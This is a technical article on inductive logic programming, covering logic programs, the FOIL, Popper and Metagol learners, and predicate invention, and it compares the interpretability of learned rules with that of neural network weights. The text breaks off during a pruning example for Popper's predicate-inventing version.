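# Learning explicit logical definitions with neural networks: inductive logic programming, predicate invention and interpretability

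## Logical rules and how they are learned from examples

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of machine learning that produces if-then rules. A learner receives facts about a set of objects and examples of a relation between them, and returns a definition of that relation in first-order logic, which can express general statements about objects and how they relate. For example, given facts about who is whose parent and a few known grandparents, it may return the rule that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y.

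Early ILP systems found such rules by searching through candidates. Some newer methods use neural networks, either by adjusting numbers that represent rules or by having a language model propose rules. One motive is interpretability, because a person can read a rule, trace what follows from it and correct it, which nobody can do directly with the numbers inside a trained network. How interpretable these methods are depends on whether the rules match the network that produced them and whether people can follow them.

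### Predicates, rules and programs

A predicate is a named property or relation, such as even or edge, that is true or false of given objects. A predicate applied to particular objects or to variables forms an atom, such as even(X) or edge(X,Y). By convention, names that begin with a capital letter are variables, and lower-case names stand for particular objects. An atom with no variables, such as edge(a,b), is called a ground atom. It is true if an arrow runs from point a to point b and false otherwise.

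A rule, or clause, has a head and a body with an arrow between them. The head is true whenever all the atoms in the body are true. A set of rules that together define one or more predicates is a logic program. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, use this one to define when a path of arrows leads from one point to another:

```
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y)
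connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), connected(Z,Y)
```

In words, X is connected to Y if an arrow runs from X to Y, or if an arrow runs from X to some Z that is connected to Y. The program is recursive because the predicate being defined also appears in the body of a rule. Recursion lets these two rules cover paths of every length. Without it, as Cropper and Dumančić (2020) show in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, paths of up to four arrows need four separate rules, and longer paths are still not covered.

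For example, the facts edge(a,b), edge(b,c) and edge(c,a) describe arrows that form a loop. Forward chaining finds what the program implies from them by applying the rules to the known facts, adding whatever follows, and repeating until a round adds nothing new.

| Round | New atoms | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | edge(a,b), edge(b,c), edge(c,a) | the facts themselves |
| 2 | connected(a,b), connected(b,c), connected(c,a) | one arrow each |
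| 3 | connected(a,c), connected(b,a), connected(c,b) | an arrow, then a connection from round 2 |
| 4 | connected(a,a), connected(b,b), connected(c,c) | an arrow, then a connection from round 3 |
| 5 | none | |

For example, round 3 derives connected(a,c). Substituting a for X, b for Z and c for Y in the recursive rule gives "connected(a,c) if edge(a,b) and connected(b,c)". Since edge(a,b) is a fact and round 2 derived connected(b,c), connected(a,c) follows. The process must stop because three points allow only nine connected atoms, and here all nine are derived.

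This procedure is based on entailment, written ⊨. A set of rules and facts entails an atom if the atom is true in every possible situation in which the rules and facts are all true. For programs as simple as this one, forward chaining reaches exactly the entailed ground atoms, so there is no need to check every possible situation, which would be impossible. ILP usually makes the closed-world assumption, under which an atom that is not entailed counts as false.

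### The learning problem

In ILP the conclusions are known and the rules are missing. The learner starts with three things: background knowledge B, a set P of positive examples of the target predicate (the one whose definition it must find), and a set N of negative examples. It looks for a logic program H such that

- B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in P, and
- B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in N.

Cropper and Dumančić call a program *complete* if it meets the first condition and *consistent* if it meets the second.

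A small example shows how a rule can meet one of the two conditions but fail the other. Without the arrow from c back to a, B holds only edge(a,b) and edge(b,c). P then contains connected(a,b), connected(b,c) and connected(a,c), and N contains the other six pairs. The rule connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y) is consistent but incomplete, because it misses connected(a,c). A looser rule, connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), edge(W,Y), holds whenever some arrow leaves X and some arrow enters Y. It covers all three positives but is inconsistent, because it also entails the negative example connected(b,b). The two-rule recursive program is both complete and consistent.

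Other programs also fit these nine examples. One that allows only paths of one or two arrows fits them perfectly but fails on longer chains. Another that lists the three positive examples as facts also fits, but it does not generalize beyond them. ILP systems therefore prefer short general programs to long lists of special cases. This preference assumes that such programs will hold up better on new data, which the two formal conditions do not guarantee.

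The right program may also need an invented predicate, one that nobody supplied. For example, Evans and Grefenstette give a solution for the even numbers when the background contains only zero and "next number". It first defines the invented predicate succ2, which means "the number two further on".

### Searching the space of programs

The number of candidate programs is enormous even for toy problems. Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna (2025), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)*, consider a learner with eight background predicates, such as odd, even, head and tail, where a rule may contain at most four atoms and four variables. They count at least 3,183,545 possible rules. Any subset of these rules is a program, so there are at least 2^3,183,545 programs, a number with nearly a million digits.

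The space of programs is also discrete. Replacing the last atom of the recursive rule, connected(Z,Y), with edge(Z,Y) limits the program to paths of at most two arrows, whereas the original covers paths of any length. No program lies halfway between those two, so a learner cannot reach the right answer through tiny improvements.

A language bias makes the search feasible by restricting which programs the learner may consider. It may cap the number of rules, atoms or variables, or declare which predicates can appear in a body and with what types of argument. It may also supply templates such as P(A,B) ← Q(A,C), R(C,B), which leave only the predicate names to fill in. The bias must be strong enough for the search to finish without excluding the right program. A learner whose templates leave out recursion, for example, will never find the definition of connected, however many examples it gets.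 Cropper and Dumančić count this trade-off among the main problems that keep ILP from wide use. Some restrictions can be derived automatically from the background facts. If these show that no number is both odd and even, the learner can ignore every rule that requires both. Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna removed such rules before the search, which in the best case cut learning time from over ten hours to two seconds.

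FOIL is a classic method for searching this space. Quinlan (1990), in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*, demonstrated it on a network of nine points, with linked-to as the background predicate and can-reach as the target. The task was therefore to learn the connected program with different predicate names. FOIL builds one rule at a time, starting with only the rule's head and repeatedly adding the atom that best separates positive from negative examples. Of the 81 pairs of points, linked-to(X1,X2) holds for ten, all positive, so the rule can-reach(X1,X2) ← linked-to(X1,X2) is complete. FOIL then removes those ten pairs from the positives it still has to cover.

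For the next rule FOIL tries linked-to(X1,X3), which brings in a new variable and leaves 18 positive and 54 negative combinations of values for X1, X2 and X3. Two different atoms would now get rid of all the negatives. Adding can-reach(X3,X2) keeps ten of the 18 positives, and adding linked-to(X3,X2) keeps six. FOIL scores each by

gain = (positives kept) × (I before − I after), where I = −log₂(share of positives).

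Positives make up a quarter of the combinations before the step, so I is 2. Afterwards they make up all of the combinations, so I is 0. The gains are 20 and 12, and FOIL picks the recursive atom.

However, FOIL could not have learned the recursive rule from the earlier loop of three arrows, even though forward chaining can run the rule on that loop. To avoid rules that call themselves forever, FOIL allows a recursive atom only if the atoms before it put the objects in a strict order. A loop has no such order, because the object a would have to come before itself.

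FOIL is also greedy, because it never reconsiders an atom it has picked except to trim surplus ones at the end. Popper, a more recent system, instead generates a whole program, tests it on the examples and turns each failure into a constraint (Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021, *Inductive logic programming at 30*). If a program entails a negative example, every more general program entails it too, so Popper can discard them all. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) applies Popper, with the same two conditions on H, to learn a table of how relations combine, and then checks the reasoning steps of language models against that table.

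### What a network stores instead

A dense neural network consists of layers that each multiply their input by a large table of numbers, called weights. Training aims to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. Gradient descent calculates how to change each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step in that direction, and repeats this many times. It requires a loss that varies smoothly with the weights, which ordinary logical rules don't provide.

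Quinlan compared FOIL with a neural network on examples that Geoffrey Hinton had used in 1986 to train the network. The examples came from two family trees with 24 people and twelve relations, such as aunt and nephew. Both learners saw 100 of the 104 queries and had to answer the remaining four. FOIL got 78 of 80 right in 20 trials, and Hinton's network got 7 of 8 right in two trials. The network's eight test cases are far too few to rank the methods on accuracy, but the methods clearly differ in what they produce, since FOIL learns a definition of each relation and the network learns weights.

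Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, on the connected task. The training data were pairs of points labelled connected or not, which are ILP's P and N without the separate edge facts. The transformer learns a list of numbers for each point and predicts a pair's label from its two lists. This works well on grid-like networks of points, where a few coordinates per point are enough to determine which points can reach which, and poorly on networks made of many separate chains. In both cases, what the transformer learns is tied to the points it was trained on, so it does not carry over to a new network of points, whereas the two rules do.

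Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, gave the transformer a better chance by using the full table of links as input, so the same weights could apply to different networks of points. Two-layer transformers trained on random 20-point networks were almost perfect on new networks of the same kind. When the networks were instead two separate chains of ten points, the transformers got almost none entirely right. Ye and colleagues proved that, in a simplified transformer whose weights treat all points alike, the weights split into two parts. One composes paths step by step, much as the recursive rule does. The other predicts a connection when both points have many links, a shortcut similar to the faulty candidate rule above that looked only for an arrow out of X and an arrow into Y.

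The fault could be corrected by changing the training data. A simplified transformer with L layers can handle paths of up to 3^L steps, or nine steps for two layers. When the training data contained only networks within that limit, standard transformers also learned the exact procedure, so gradient descent can find the algorithm. But high accuracy on familiar data did not show whether a model had learned the algorithm or the shortcut. Telling them apart took a mathematical analysis of the weights, whereas a reader can see how the two candidate rules differ by reading them.

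### From Plotkin to neural methods

The logical side of the field goes back to about 1970, when Gordon Plotkin worked out how to compute the most specific rule that covers two given rules. In 1981 Ehud Shapiro's Model Inference System learned programs in the logic programming language Prolog from positive and negative examples. In 1990 Quinlan's FOIL borrowed statistical scoring from decision-tree learning. Stephen Muggleton named the field in his 1991 paper *Inductive logic programming*, and Muggleton and De Raedt (1994) repeated his definition of it as the intersection of inductive learning and logic programming. Drug design became a leading application. In the 2010s newer systems made recursive programs much easier to learn, often by using general-purpose solvers for the search, and in 2017 Evans and Grefenstette, at DeepMind, reformulated the problem so that it could be searched by gradient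 descent.

Evans and Grefenstette gave two reasons for turning to neural methods, the first of which was mislabelled data. Suppose someone mistakenly puts connected(a,c) in N, the set of negative examples. The correct program entails connected(a,c), so it no longer meets the formal definition of a solution, and a strict learner must either fail or return a contorted program. They wrote that traditional systems cannot learn the intended rule if any example is mislabelled.

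Cropper and Dumančić call it "a common misconception" that ILP cannot handle noisy data. FOIL already stopped extending a rule when the rule would take more bits to write down than the examples it explained, and it would keep an imperfect rule if it was at least 85 per cent accurate. Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, note that most ILP approaches learn from noisy data. One cost function they describe adds the number of atoms in the program to the number of examples it gets wrong, so a single wrong label adds one to the correct program's score instead of ruling it out. Some systems do have trouble with noise, including the original version of Popper, where a wrong label could lead the system to discard the correct program along with everything more general. Wahlig (2022), in *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures*, relaxed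 Popper's constraints to cope with such errors, which slowed the search.

The other reason, that traditional ILP needs symbolic input, has held up better. An atom such as edge(a,b) must already be marked true or false. Traditional ILP can't use a photograph of a diagram with arrows until another program has decided which arrows it shows, and any error that program makes enters the background knowledge as a certain fact. Cropper and Dumančić agree that this is a major limitation, because images and speech do not always translate cleanly into symbols. To address it, Evans and Grefenstette replaced true and false with soft truth values, numbers between 0 and 1, so that a network's uncertain output for an image could feed directly into the rules.

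## Why explicit rules can be easier to inspect than network weights

Soft truth values would be of little use if the trained network were as hard to read as any other. Evans and Grefenstette kept explicit rules because people can inspect, understand and verify a learned program, and they put this first among ILP's advantages.

### Michie's three criteria

The wish for readable results is older than neural ILP. In 1982 the AI researcher Donald Michie described a "Human Window", the range of computations that a brain with limited speed and memory can follow. Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues trace the demand for intelligible predictions back to this idea in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023). They also cite Kopec's 1982 work on what happens when a machine's advice falls outside the window. Kopec studied chess endgames and described disasters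 such as the reactor meltdown at Three Mile Island.

In 1988 Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, restate as follows:

- **Weak:** the learner's predictions improve as it gets more data.
- **Strong:** the learner also provides its hypotheses in symbolic form.
- **Ultra-strong:** the learner also teaches the hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than people who studied only the training data.

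On the connected task, a transformer whose accuracy rises with more labelled pairs meets the weak criterion. FOIL meets the strong one because it returns two rules. It would meet the ultra-strong one only if people who had read those rules judged new pairs better than people who had seen only the positive and negative examples.

Definitions of machine learning from the 1990s kept only predictive accuracy, because it was easy to measure and comprehensibility was not. Muggleton and colleagues think this favoured statistical methods over symbolic ones. The strong criterion, which requires symbolic output, survived mainly in ILP. Symbolic form does not make a result intelligible to everyone, however. Baskar and colleagues point out that intelligibility in Michie's sense is a relation between a machine, its message and a particular person. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*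 (Ai, 2020) reports that a learned logic theory too demanding for its readers left them worse off than people who learned unaided.

### What a reader can do with two rules

The program for connected shows what the strong criterion offers in practice:

```
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y)
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), connected(Z,Y)
```

A reader can see in a few seconds that the rules don't mention any particular point or depend on the number of arrows. The program therefore cannot have memorized the points in its training data, and it cannot be using the arrow-counting shortcut that Ye and colleagues found in transformers.

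Reading a dense network's weights in this way fails, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the alternatives. A common one is to train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the first network's internal activity as a combination of features that people can try to label. But two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways, so the second may contain features that the original lacks. Researchers also need cases with a known answer to test such methods. *Pando* (2026) provides some by fine-tuning language models on decision rules chosen in advance, each depending on one to four of ten listed fields, such as a film's release year. It then tests whether interpretability methods can recover the planted rule, a step that a logic program doesn't require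 because its rules are already written out.

**Tracing one conclusion.** On the loop of arrows from a to b to c and back to a, someone might ask why the program concludes that a is connected to itself. The answer takes three lines:

```
connected(a,a)  because  edge(a,b) and connected(b,a)
connected(b,a)  because  edge(b,c) and connected(c,a)
connected(c,a)  because  edge(c,a)
```

Each line is one of the two rules with names in place of variables, and the trace ends in three facts. If the conclusion is wrong, one of those facts or rules must be wrong.

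A valid trace can include unnecessary facts. For example, connected(a,b) follows from edge(a,b) alone, but a derivation that goes once around the loop uses all three arrows. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) notes a similar problem in decision trees (flow charts of tests), where a path can contain any number of redundant tests. In a decision list, the first rule whose conditions hold gives the answer. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) shows that this rule's conditions do not fully explain the answer, because the earlier rules must also fail. The connected program avoids this problem because its rules have no order and no negation. Negative answers are harder to justify, because showing that a is not connected to some point d generally requires running forward chaining to the end without deriving connected(a,d).

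The nearest equivalent for a neural network is circuit tracing, which looks for the internal components that contributed to a particular output. *ADAG* (2026) automates much of this work. It finds important features, groups them, and has one language model describe each group while another scores the descriptions.

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) traced how small transformers find the next step on a path from a start to a goal, a task close to *connected*. For each input, they altered the network's attention weights, which control how much one position in the input draws on another, and noted which changes affected the answer. They then altered parts of the input to find what information each important weight depended on. The networks stored, for each point, a set of points reachable from it, and merged these sets layer by layer. This account explained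 almost all the examples.

However, the number of runs per input grows with the number of layers, the square of the input length and the number of features altered. For six layers and an input of 128 symbols, that is about 98,000 runs for each altered feature. Saparov and colleagues add that the networks may also use other methods on some examples. Barez and colleagues say it is generally hard to tell whether a mechanism is sufficient to produce a behaviour or is only one of several that jointly produce it. Most current methods also explain only a single output token (a word or part of one).

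A graph here is any set of points with arrows between them. For every graph, the program concludes that x is connected to y exactly when a path of one or more arrows leads from x to y. The proof has two parts.

- *The program derives nothing false.* The first rule needs an arrow, which is a path of one step. The recursive rule puts an arrow in front of a connection that the program has already derived. If that connection matches a real path, so does the new one.
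- *The program misses nothing.* The first rule covers every path of one arrow. A path of n + 1 arrows is an arrow followed by a path of n arrows, so if the program covers all paths of length n, the recursive rule extends this to length n + 1.

Neither half depends on the number of points, so the result also holds for graphs that nobody has ever tested.

Proofs about neural networks are also possible. In the closest comparison, Ye and colleagues proved that their simplified transformer with L layers cannot work reliably beyond 3^L steps, because for any choice of non-negative weights it fails on some graph with points 3^L + 1 steps apart. In their experiments, trained two-layer models were reliable only for pairs up to nine steps apart. Forward chaining has no such limit because it repeats until it finds nothing new.

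It is harder to rule out a capability in a large model. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Searching a more readable stand-in for the model cannot confirm absence either, because the original may contain a mechanism that the stand-in lacks.

**Changing one rule.** Deleting the recursive rule limits the program to direct arrows, so on the three-arrow loop it derives three connected atoms instead of nine. If the only arrows run from a to b and from b to c, adding the rule edge(X,Y) ← edge(Y,X) lets paths follow arrows in both directions, which raises the number of connected atoms from three to nine.

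An edit can still be wrong. For example, adding connected(X,Y) ← connected(Y,X) is not enough to make the program treat every arrow as two-way. If the only arrows run from c to a and from c to b, the program never derives connected(a,b), even though two-way arrows would link a to b through c. A reader can find this mistake by working through the rules. Because the program has no negation, adding a rule never removes a conclusion, and deleting a rule never adds one.

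Language models have no separate rule to delete, so editing them means changing weights. ROME, for example, finds the layer that contributes most to recalling a fact and alters the weights there. According to *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods of this kind do well on the edited fact but average below 50 per cent on tests of whether related facts change with it. *ChainEdit* (2025) identifies the hardest part as combining the new fact with the model's existing chains of reasoning. In a logic program, replacing the fact edge(a,b) with another automatically updates the conclusions that depend on it.

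Editing a network's weights can also affect knowledge that the edit was not meant to change. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, tested eight methods for making a language model forget a topic, using more than 350,000 questions on biology and related subjects. All eight reduced accuracy most on topics close to the target. Removing knowledge of virology, for example, may harm answers about allergies. Barez and colleagues report that newer editing methods have largely reduced such side effects, which narrows the gap between weights and explicit rules. But people who edit weights still have to find the side effects by testing, whereas they could work out the consequences of changing a rule from the program.

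### Rules as the model and rules as an explanation

These operations show how a decision was made only if the rules produced it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanations, which people produce afterwards and may be useful without describing the mechanism.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions in areas such as medicine and criminal justice should use models that are interpretable from the start. Her main argument is that an explanation perfectly faithful to an opaque model could replace it, while any other explanation is wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a user may not know which ones.

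An explanation that matches a model's outputs can still misdescribe how the model calculates them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

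Other explanations are too vague to be proved wrong. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that a network relies on, but Rudin shows a picture whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "flute" are nearly identical. Using a separate model to explain a network also gives engineers two models to debug instead of one.

Rules taken from a neural network can either replace it or serve as a post-hoc explanation of it. If they replace the network, a trace of the rules applied gives the real reason for each answer. If the network still makes the decisions, the value of the rules depends on how closely they match its behavior.

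### Objections

Rudin calls it a myth that models must be less accurate to be readable. She writes that a model with three rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, but being able to interpret the results and correct the data brought significant improvements.

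However, Rudin's claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, and she accepts that deep learning has major advantages on images. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI*, add that logic is poorly suited to complex non-linear boundaries between classes. In protein research, for example, King (2026) recalls in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* his work up to 1990 on comprehensible learned rules for predicting secondary structure, the local folding patterns of proteins. But the qualitative advance in predicting whole structures came later, from AlphaFold 2, a deep neural network.

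Rules also need predicates that describe the problem. Lipton observes that a model's parts make sense to a reader only if its inputs do. Baskar and colleagues discuss a system that diagnosed Covid-19 from X-rays, using neural networks to score medical features and a decision tree to combine the scores. In one case the explanation for "not Covid" began with a low probability of air-space opacification, a cloudy area in the lung. A senior radiologist objected that the explanation left out such an area in the right upper lobe. The radiologist could challenge the diagnosis because the explanation was readable, but the error was probably in the network's score, which no rule explained.

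Lipton also denies that rules are interpretable by nature. He argues that a person cannot hold a huge rule list in mind, and that such a list may be less transparent than a compact network. He is right about reading a whole program, but he also notes that a decision tree can grow much faster than the path a single prediction takes through it. Similarly, a program with 500 rules may need only three of them to reach a given conclusion, so a person can check that conclusion without understanding the rest. Designers can also limit size directly. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its decision trees so that people can follow them, and a language bias can limit the size of programs in ILP.

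Invented predicates make even short programs harder to read. Evans and Grefenstette concede that large programs with many of them become less readable. Their definition of even numbers uses a helper named succ2, which is easy to guess, but a learner might call it inv1:

```
even(X) ← zero(X)
even(X) ← even(Y), inv1(Y,X)
inv1(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y)
```

A reader now has to work out from the last line that inv1 means "two further on". This is easy for one helper and much harder for dozens that refer to each other. Evans and Grefenstette reply that even a complicated program will be easier to understand than a large array of numbers. They offer no experiment to support this, and researchers who study networks rarely rely on the raw numbers alone. A better reply is that meaningless names affect only some of the operations. A computer can trace a conclusion through inv1, or delete one of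 its rules, even if nobody knows what inv1 means. Once someone has worked out the meaning, they can rename inv1 throughout the program without changing any conclusion about even numbers.

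## Predicate invention in symbolic rule learners

The helper inv1 in the even-number program comes from predicate invention, in which a learner introduces a new predicate and writes the rules that define it. According to Cropper and Morel (2021), in *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, a program contains an invented predicate if it uses a predicate symbol that appears in neither the background knowledge nor the examples. Programmers do something similar when they write a helper function to avoid repeating code. Muggleton and Buntine proposed a first method in 1988, but according to Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton (2020), in *Turning 30*, the early attempts failed, and popular systems such as FOIL did not use predicate invention.

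### Useful and necessary inventions

The standard example comes from family trees. A learner has facts about who is whose mother or father and must define grandparent. Without invention it needs four rules, one for each combination. One of them is grandparent(X,Y) ← mother(X,Z), mother(Z,Y), and the other three replace the first mother, the second or both with father. With invention three rules are enough:

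```
inv(X,Y) ← father(X,Y)
inv(X,Y) ← mother(X,Y)
grandparent(X,Y) ← inv(X,Z), inv(Z,Y)
```

A reader will recognize inv as parent. Inventing it shrinks the program from twelve atoms to seven, and the reduction grows with each generation. Great-grandparent takes eight rules without invention, because each of the three steps can go through a mother or a father. With invention it still takes three, since only the body of the last rule changes, to inv(X,Z), inv(Z,W), inv(W,Y). An ancestor ten generations back would take 1,024 rules without invention and still only three with it.

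Cropper and Morel call an invention *useful* if it allows a smaller solution, and *necessary* if the learner's space of allowed programs contains no solution without it. The invented parent is merely useful, because the four-rule program is also correct. For an invention that no amount of extra rules can replace, suppose the target is cyclic(X), which is true if X lies on a loop of arrows, and the only background predicate is edge. This program works:

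```
cyclic(X) ← inv1(X,X)
inv1(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y)
inv1(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), inv1(Z,Y)
```

Here inv1 is the familiar predicate connected. Without it, a learner can write one rule for loops of one arrow, another for loops of two, and so on, but no finite list of such rules covers every loop. If a rule with k edge atoms in its body fires on a loop of more than k arrows, it leaves at least one arrow unused. The rule would still fire with that arrow removed, although no loop would remain, so the rule is wrong. Letting cyclic appear in the body doesn't help, because such a rule needs a cyclic atom to start from, and on a long loop no correct rule can derive the first one.

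Other invented predicates are necessary only because the learner limits the length of its rules. The predicate succ2, which *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025) also uses as its example of invention, is unnecessary if a rule may have three atoms in its body, since even(X) ← even(Y), succ(Y,Z), succ(Z,X) expresses the same rule without it.

The same caution applies to a result in *Satisfiability Modulo Theory Meets Inductive Logic Programming* (2025). In its test problems, the learner must predict whether a point is active, which may depend on the score of another point two arrows away. Learning without invention failed on all but the simplest problem, and the paper concludes that the structure is "simply inexpressible" without an auxiliary predicate. But the paper also writes one such pattern as a single rule, so the pattern is inexpressible only under the limits that the learner imposed: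 active(A) ← edge(A,B), edge(B,C), score(C) > τ. Invention alone was also not enough. The system PyGol invented reach2, meaning "two arrows away", but its predictions remained poor until Z3, a solver that can handle arithmetic, fitted the threshold τ.

### How invention changes the size of the search

A smaller program is easier to find, but a new predicate also gives the learner more symbols to combine. Cropper, Morel and Muggleton (2019), in *Learning higher-order logic programs*, prove a bound that makes it possible to compare the two effects. It applies to learners that build rules from metarules, which are templates with blanks where the predicate names go. Two of them are enough for the family example:

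```
ident:  P(A,B) ← Q(A,B)
chain:  P(A,B) ← Q(A,C), R(C,B)
```

A metarule with at most j body atoms has at most j + 1 blanks, counting the one in the head. With p predicate symbols to choose from, there are at most p^(j+1) ways to fill them. With m metarules there are at most m·p^(j+1) different rules, and a program of n rules makes that choice n times. The number of programs is therefore at most

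(m·p^(j+1))^n = m^n · p^((1+j)n).

For grandparent, m and j are both 2. The symbols are grandparent, mother and father, plus inv if the learner invents it.

| Search | Rules (n) | Symbols (p) | Programs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without invention | 4 | 3 | 54^4 = 8,503,056 |
| With inv, saving one rule | 3 | 4 | 128^3 = 2,097,152 |
| With inv, saving no rule | 4 | 4 | 128^4 = 268,435,456 |

The invention cuts the space to about a quarter because it removes a rule. If it removed none, the space would be about 32 times as large as it was without the invention. The reduction is far greater for great-grandparent. With two metarules of up to three body atoms, eight rules over three symbols allow about 4.7 × 10^17 programs, while three rules over four symbols allow 134,217,728.

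How much a new symbol increases the number of possible programs also depends on how many symbols there already are. If a learner has 20 symbols, adding one more multiplies the number of four-rule programs by only 1.8, whereas removing a rule then divides it by 18,522. Invention is therefore more worthwhile when the learner already has many symbols, provided that it shortens the program.

These figures are upper limits because they include a third blank for ident, which has only two, and count each ordering of the same rules as a separate program. A learner guided by the examples will also search only part of the space.

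A smaller space also reduces the number of examples needed. Cropper, Morel and Muggleton use a standard result, the Blumer bound, for learners that return a program consistent with all their examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the program's error rate is at most ε once the number of examples reaches (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)), where |H| is the number of programs in the space. For 10 per cent error and 95 per cent confidence, the three rows of the table require 190, 176 and 225 examples. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of |H|, invention in this example affects the search much more than the amount of data required.

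### Metagol

Metagol, which Cropper and Muggleton released in 2016, invents predicates while it tries to prove the positive examples. For each atom that it has to prove, it goes through three steps:

1. It tries to prove the atom from the background knowledge.
2. If that fails, it tries the rules that it has already added to its program.
3. If that fails too, it picks a metarule, fills the blanks so that the head matches the atom, adds the resulting rule to the program and goes on to prove the body.

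After proving all the positive examples, Metagol checks the negative ones. If the program entails any of them, Metagol goes back and tries other ways of filling the blanks.

To find a program with the fewest rules, Metagol starts with a limit of one rule and raises the limit by one whenever the search fails. With a limit of d rules, it can invent up to d − 1 predicates, so a one-rule program has no invented predicates and a three-rule program has at most two.

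Suppose that Metagol has four positive examples of grandparent, one for each combination of mother and father. The first is grandparent(ann,cal), and the background contains mother(ann,bob) and father(bob,cal). No program of one or two rules covers all four examples, so Metagol reaches a limit of three. One successful path through the search then looks like this:

| Atom to prove | Rule that Metagol adds |
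|---|---|
| grandparent(ann,cal) | grandparent(A,B) ← inv(A,C), inv(C,B) |
| inv(ann,C) | inv(A,B) ← mother(A,B), which makes C bob |
| inv(bob,cal) | inv(A,B) ← father(A,B), because bob is not cal's mother |

Metagol built the whole program from the first example alone, and the other three examples follow without new rules. It arrived at the concept of a parent without being given it as a target, because using the same symbol in both blanks of the chain metarule kept the program within three rules.

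The positive examples alone don't require an invented predicate, however. If grandparent replaces inv in all three rules, the program still covers every positive example. But it then defines ancestor, so it also makes ann a grandparent of her own child. A learner that allows this kind of recursion needs a negative example such as grandparent(ann,bob) to reject the program.

Reusing an invented predicate can make a program much shorter. Cropper and Morel asked several systems to learn a plan that moves a robot k steps to the right, when the only background predicate moves it one step. For 16 steps, Metagol needed four rules. Three define invented predicates that move the robot two, four and eight steps, and the fourth defines the target. Each rule uses the previous predicate twice, starting with the one-step background predicate. A version of Metagol that could not reuse its inventions would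 have needed 15 rules, and it performed poorly. Metagol did best in this test without recursive metarules. When Cropper and Morel added one, it did badly, which they attribute to its inefficient search.

Metagol's main weakness is that a person has to supply the metarules. With only ident and chain, for instance, it cannot define great-grandparent in a single rule and has to invent a second predicate for two of the three steps. If the metarules are too restrictive, it finds no solution. In a test of ten list-processing puzzles, such as finding a duplicate or dropping the last element, Metagol scored 50 per cent on seven, the same as guessing.

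*Self-Supervised Inductive Logic Programming* (2025) introduces Poker, a system meant to remove this burden. The user supplies a general set of metarules, meant to cover every program over the given vocabulary, instead of choosing metarules for each task, and Poker generates the invented symbols automatically. Such a general set would normally allow many useless programs, so each metarule has constraints on how to fill its blanks, mainly to control recursion. For example, the constraints exclude left recursion, in which the body of a rule begins with the predicate that the rule defines, as in the false definition of grandparent above.

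### Popper

Popper, which tests whole programs and learns from their failures, needs no metarules. Cropper and Morel (2020) illustrate the method in *Learning programs by learning from failures* with a learner that must find the last letter of a word. The positive examples pair laura with a and penelope with e, while the negative examples pair emma with m and james with e. The learner has eight candidate programs, built from predicates such as head (the first letter), tail (everything after the first letter) and reverse.

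The first candidate returns the first letter of the word. It covers neither positive example, so it is too specific. Adding conditions to a rule can only make it cover less, so Popper also discards two other candidates that add conditions to this one.

The second candidate Popper tries returns the second letter. By coincidence, this covers both positive examples, since the second letters of laura and penelope are also their last letters. But it also covers emma with m, so it is too general. Adding more rules can only make it cover more, so Popper discards two candidates that combine this rule with another.

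The third candidate reverses the word and returns the first letter, which is correct. Popper found it after testing three of the eight programs, and skipped four others because the two failures had ruled them out.

The space of programs is far too large to list, so Popper encodes the allowed programs for a solver for answer set programming, a kind of logic programming designed for hard combinatorial problems. Each answer is a candidate program. When a candidate fails, Popper adds a constraint on later answers. It tries larger programs only after exhausting smaller ones, so its first solution has the fewest atoms.

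The original Popper could not invent predicates, so Cropper and Morel added this ability in a version named Poppi. If a program may have up to n rules, Poppi lets the solver use up to n − 1 invented predicates, which leaves at least one rule for the target. The solver also chooses how many arguments each invented predicate has, and Poppi works out their types from how the program uses them. An invented predicate must appear in the head of some rule and in the body of some rule, because otherwise it would have no definition or no use. The solver may use inv2 only if it also uses inv1, so that it doesn't produce the same program twice with different predicate names.

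Invention also called for a new kind of pruning. Suppose that this program covers no positive examples at all:

```
f(A,B) ← inv(A,C), inv(C,B)
inv(A,B) ← tail(A,C), tail(C,B)
```

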